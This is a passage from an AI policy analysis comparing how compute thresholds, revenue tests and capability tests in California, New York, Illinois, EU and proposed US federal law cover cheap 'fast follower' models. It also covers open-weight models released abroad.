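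California counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the first training run. A developer therefore can't get under the line by moving work to a later stage, but it can get under it by waiting. Suppose a leader trains a model with C operations, and the amount needed for the same ability falls by a factor of g each year. A follower can match the leader while staying under a threshold T after

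t = ln(C/T) / ln g

years. If the leader used 2 × 10^26 operations and the requirement falls threefold a year, the follower can stay under 10^26 after about seven and a half months. If distillation cut its computing by more than half, it wouldn't have to wait at all.

Even leading models may now fall below the American threshold. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations. His statement covers some models that advanced the state of the art. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, Kaplan's figure includes reinforcement learning, so it is comparable with California's threshold. Another user replied that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still be above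 the threshold.

If so, Anthropic is still a "frontier developer" in California, but the duties that apply to each frontier model don't cover most of the models it released in 2026. They also wouldn't cover a follower that matches one of those models at lower cost. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants every developer above 10^26 operations to make a full safety showing, as *Certified Safe* does. An equivalence rule with the same threshold would miss the same followers, and might not cover the reference model either. backslashN worries that international agreements would also be less effective, because many proposals depend on monitoring large data centres.

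*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) examines a different measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed that laboratories set limits based partly on loss and promise not to cross them until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. A limit on loss could cover a follower however little its developer had spent. But Kaplan points out that pretraining loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. A follower that learned to attack networks at that stage could be dangerous even if its loss was unremarkable.

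### Revenue and spending

California's law, usually called SB 53, puts its heaviest duties on "large frontier developers". The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* defines these as companies that have trained a frontier model and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Amazon easily meets the revenue threshold, but the law covers its follower, Ergo, only if training it took more than 10^26 operations.

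Using last year's revenue also creates a delay. If a start-up's revenue rose from $400 million in 2026 to $2 billion in 2027, the company wouldn't count as large until January 2028. It could release several followers in the meantime.

Lawmakers narrowed SB 53 in response to opponents, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). They raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, excluded models below the computing threshold, and removed the state attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers.

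In the text published as ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the legislature found that models the law leaves out, those from smaller companies or "behind the frontier", may in future pose significant catastrophic risk and may need further legislation. Followers fit that description well. The Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027, and every year after, whether to update the law's definitions, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. The department can only advise, so a change would still take a new law.

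New York tried a more direct approach. The version of its RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model, if the new model's computing cost more than $5 million. DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million would have just exceeded that threshold. But the bill applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models, so it would not have covered a cheap follower from a small company. The state would also have had to prove distillation, which is difficult when a developer does it covertly.

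New York's RAISE Act no longer seems to include the distillation clause. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that KPMG says were designed to align it with many of California's provisions. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) says that RAISE "harmonizes directly with existing rules". California's definition has no distillation clause, and Crowell & Moring describes New York's purely in terms of the 10^26 training-compute threshold. On that reading, the New York law doesn't cover a model distilled from Claude or GPT unless the model's own training exceeds that threshold.

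### Europe's capability test

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that "match or exceed" those recorded in the most advanced models. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has them. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue that its model is an exception.

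The Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. It can act on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. It considers, among other things, the model's size, training data, benchmark results and number of users. The Act presumes that a model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU has a large effect on the European market. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes that the EU covers more models and more kinds of harm than any American state does.

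This is the only trigger in force that was written with something like a follower in mind, but its wording leaves a gap. A fast follower is nearly always slightly behind, as Kimi K3.1 Pro was when its weights came out, so a strict reading of "match or exceed" wouldn't cover it. A more sensible reading would count the leading models of the past several months among "the most advanced models." The Commission can also designate a model for its impact, which would let it reach a follower that becomes popular.

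A model with open weights can still be designated as having systemic risk, and its developer then loses the exemption from some paperwork that the Act gives developers of open-source models. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum applies to any company with a turnover below €500 million, so a small developer of a follower can be fined a larger share of its turnover than a leader's developer can. For a company with a turnover of €50 million, the maximum fine is 30% of turnover.

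Europe uses comparison to decide which models need a safety assessment, and then requires the full assessment. Supporters of equivalence want the assessment itself to be a comparison too, which the code allows only under its narrow rule for "similarly safe or safer" models. The European approach covers followers better than the American thresholds do, because a developer can't avoid assessment by spending less on training, and it doesn't depend on the leading model being safe. Its weakness is that somebody has to measure the follower's capabilities soon after release. A regulator could start with the developer's own announcement, since companies that have caught up with the leaders usually publish the scores that show it.

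### What the American state laws require

Covering a follower achieves little if the law then requires little of it. The table leaves out many details:

| Law | Models covered | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Those with high-impact capabilities, presumed above 10^25 operations; the Commission can designate others | Assess and reduce systemic risks, secure the model, report serious incidents |
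| California, SB 53 | Above 10^26 operations | Publish a transparency report; large developers must also publish a safety framework |
| New York, RAISE Act | Above 10^26 operations | Similar to California's |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Above 10^26 operations | Similar to California's, plus independent audits |

SB 53 sets no minimum level of safety. According to the Assembly's Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the law "simply requires developers to explain whether and how" they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, meaning risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A developer could comply by publishing an honest account of weak safeguards. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the conservative think tank AEI, compares the three state laws and calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

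Illinois is the first state to require independent safety audits of frontier models, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. But the audits don't begin until January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). At their recent pace, open-weight models will have had time to match today's leaders several times over by then.

SB 53 weakens the argument that a follower adds little risk. Under the law's marginal-risk exemption, a risk doesn't count as catastrophic if it comes from information that people can already get in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, the law's term for a broad, general-purpose AI model. A developer can point to a textbook that contains the same instructions as its model's answer, but not to a competitor's model. California therefore uses something close to a "pre-AI" baseline,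 and a follower gets no credit for the unguarded models that came before it.

California may soon extend the law. In November 2026 it published recommendations that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies, with independent testing during training and after release. The state would also gain the power to order an emergency shutdown, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). On December 7 lawmakers introduced AB 1, which would put many of these ideas into law. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *RTFB*, a commentary that strongly supports the bill, that it would lower the computing threshold to 10^25 and place outside evaluators inside the companies.

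The new threshold would cover many more models, including some followers and probably some of the Claude models below the current threshold, but it would still have missed DeepSeek-R1. If the compute needed to match a given model falls threefold each year, as in the earlier formula, then after about two years and nine months a follower could match a model that took 2 × 10^26 operations while using fewer than 10^25. A lower threshold delays this, but it needs to be cut regularly or paired with a capability test.

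### The federal proposals

No federal law yet requires fast followers to show that their models are as safe as the ones they match. On November 18, California Governor Gavin Newsom was still accusing the federal government of failing to create any meaningful oversight of AI. Congress has several proposals, which differ in how they would treat followers.

The most detailed is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which three Republicans and three Democrats introduced in the House in July. Restrepo (2026), in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, describes it as part of a broader plan called the Great American AI Act. It starts at the familiar 10^26 operations and adds duties as the developer gets larger:

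- Large developers would have to publish a safety framework and follow it.
- The very largest would also have to hire independent verifiers that the government had licensed.
- The Commerce Department would set the minimum requirements for the frameworks.

As written, the act would miss most cheap followers because they fall below both its computing threshold and its threshold for developer size. But the government could change these thresholds by regulation, without Congress, which matters a great deal for models that appear within months. California lacks this flexibility because its legislature removed it from SB 53.

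Senate negotiators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have considered a stronger measure but had not published a text by mid-September. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, developers would have to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and the government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe. A company could challenge the decision in federal court.

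This draft would apply to models with "the most advanced capabilities". Reuters reports that the American companies with such models are Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Basing coverage on capability is a good way to reach followers, but a definition limited to the very best models would leave out one that is three months behind. If the final text covered only models within 5% of the best score on some index, the law could stop covering a follower when a leader released a better model, even though the follower would be as dangerous as before. Setting the threshold at a fixed level of danger, such as the ability to carry out a complete cyberattack, would avoid this.

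Stan reports that the draft would also override state laws. If Congress did that while covering only the leaders, followers could end up less regulated than if it had done nothing, because any that California had covered with a lower threshold would again be exempt.

Anthropic had its own bill, which Politico published in October. The Next Web reported that the bill would not require outside evaluators to have a licence, and that the government could block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk. It would also override some state laws, though Anthropic promised to rewrite that part. The government would bear the burden of proof for blocking a release, and this would be especially hard to meet for a follower. Its developer could make the marginal-risk argument in court, saying that people already had access to similar models and that nothing catastrophic had happened.

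None of these proposals would require a follower to match a reference model's safety. The FRONTIER Act is the furthest along because it has a published text and sponsors, but supporters would have to reintroduce it if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends on January 3, 2027.

### Open-weight models published abroad

Most of the followers with known weak safeguards come from Chinese companies that publish their models' weights. The AI Act applies to any developer that puts a model on the EU market, wherever it is based. A company with European customers has a reason to pay a fine, but one that only publishes weights and sells nothing in Europe may have no assets there for the Commission to collect from.

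American export controls can make training more expensive for a foreign developer, but they don't stop it from releasing the models it trains. In January 2025 the Commerce Department restricted American companies from supplying Z.ai, which later published GLM-5.3.

Governments have more power over the companies between a foreign developer and its users:

| Who | What a government can require | What remains possible |
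|---|---|---|
| Services that run the model for customers | Test it, add filters, check customers' identity, or stop offering it | Running it on other hardware |
| Companies that rent out servers | Identify large customers and act on reports of abuse | Hiding which model is running |
| Sites that host the weights | Remove the files | Downloading them from a site abroad |
| App makers | Name the model they use and show that their product is safe | Building a private tool |
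| Government agencies | Buy only models that have passed a test | Use by everyone else |

Companies that run the model for customers are the best place to start, because they see their customers' requests and can add filters. Each could also pay for one assessment and spread the cost over all its customers. A company that only rents out servers sees much less, and its customers would object if it inspected everything they ran.

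American state law makes little use of this power. CSIS points out that SB 53 and RAISE put duties only on developers. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would also have put duties on companies that provide computing, but Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Under current laws, an American company can offer customers a Chinese model that lacks safeguards without first testing it for catastrophic risks.

Some governments have already restricted apps. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' personal data, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores. The weights of DeepSeek's R1 model remained available online. The following month, Australia banned DeepSeek's products from government devices. Both decisions concerned data and security rather than dangerous capabilities, but they show how quickly a government can restrict a foreign service.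 Governments can also use purchasing to influence developers that want government contracts, but this gives them no leverage over a developer that gives its model away.

An emergency shutdown depends even more on who controls the model. CSIS, whose analysis runs to June 2026, found that support for shutdown requirements had faded after SB 1047, but California's November recommendations and AB 1 have revived the idea. The developer of a closed follower can switch off its servers. For an open-weight model, the state could order American services to stop running it and websites to take down the files. The state couldn't shut down copies on private computers, and the shutdown duty in SB 1047 covered only copies that the developer still controlled.

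These limits strengthen the case against a release condition for open-weight followers. They are a much weaker objection to conditions on closed followers, or on companies that offer open-weight followers to paying customers. They also make it crucial to test open-weight models before release. If Z.ai had wanted European or American business enough to submit GLM-5.3 for testing first, a regulator could have required changes before anyone else had a copy.
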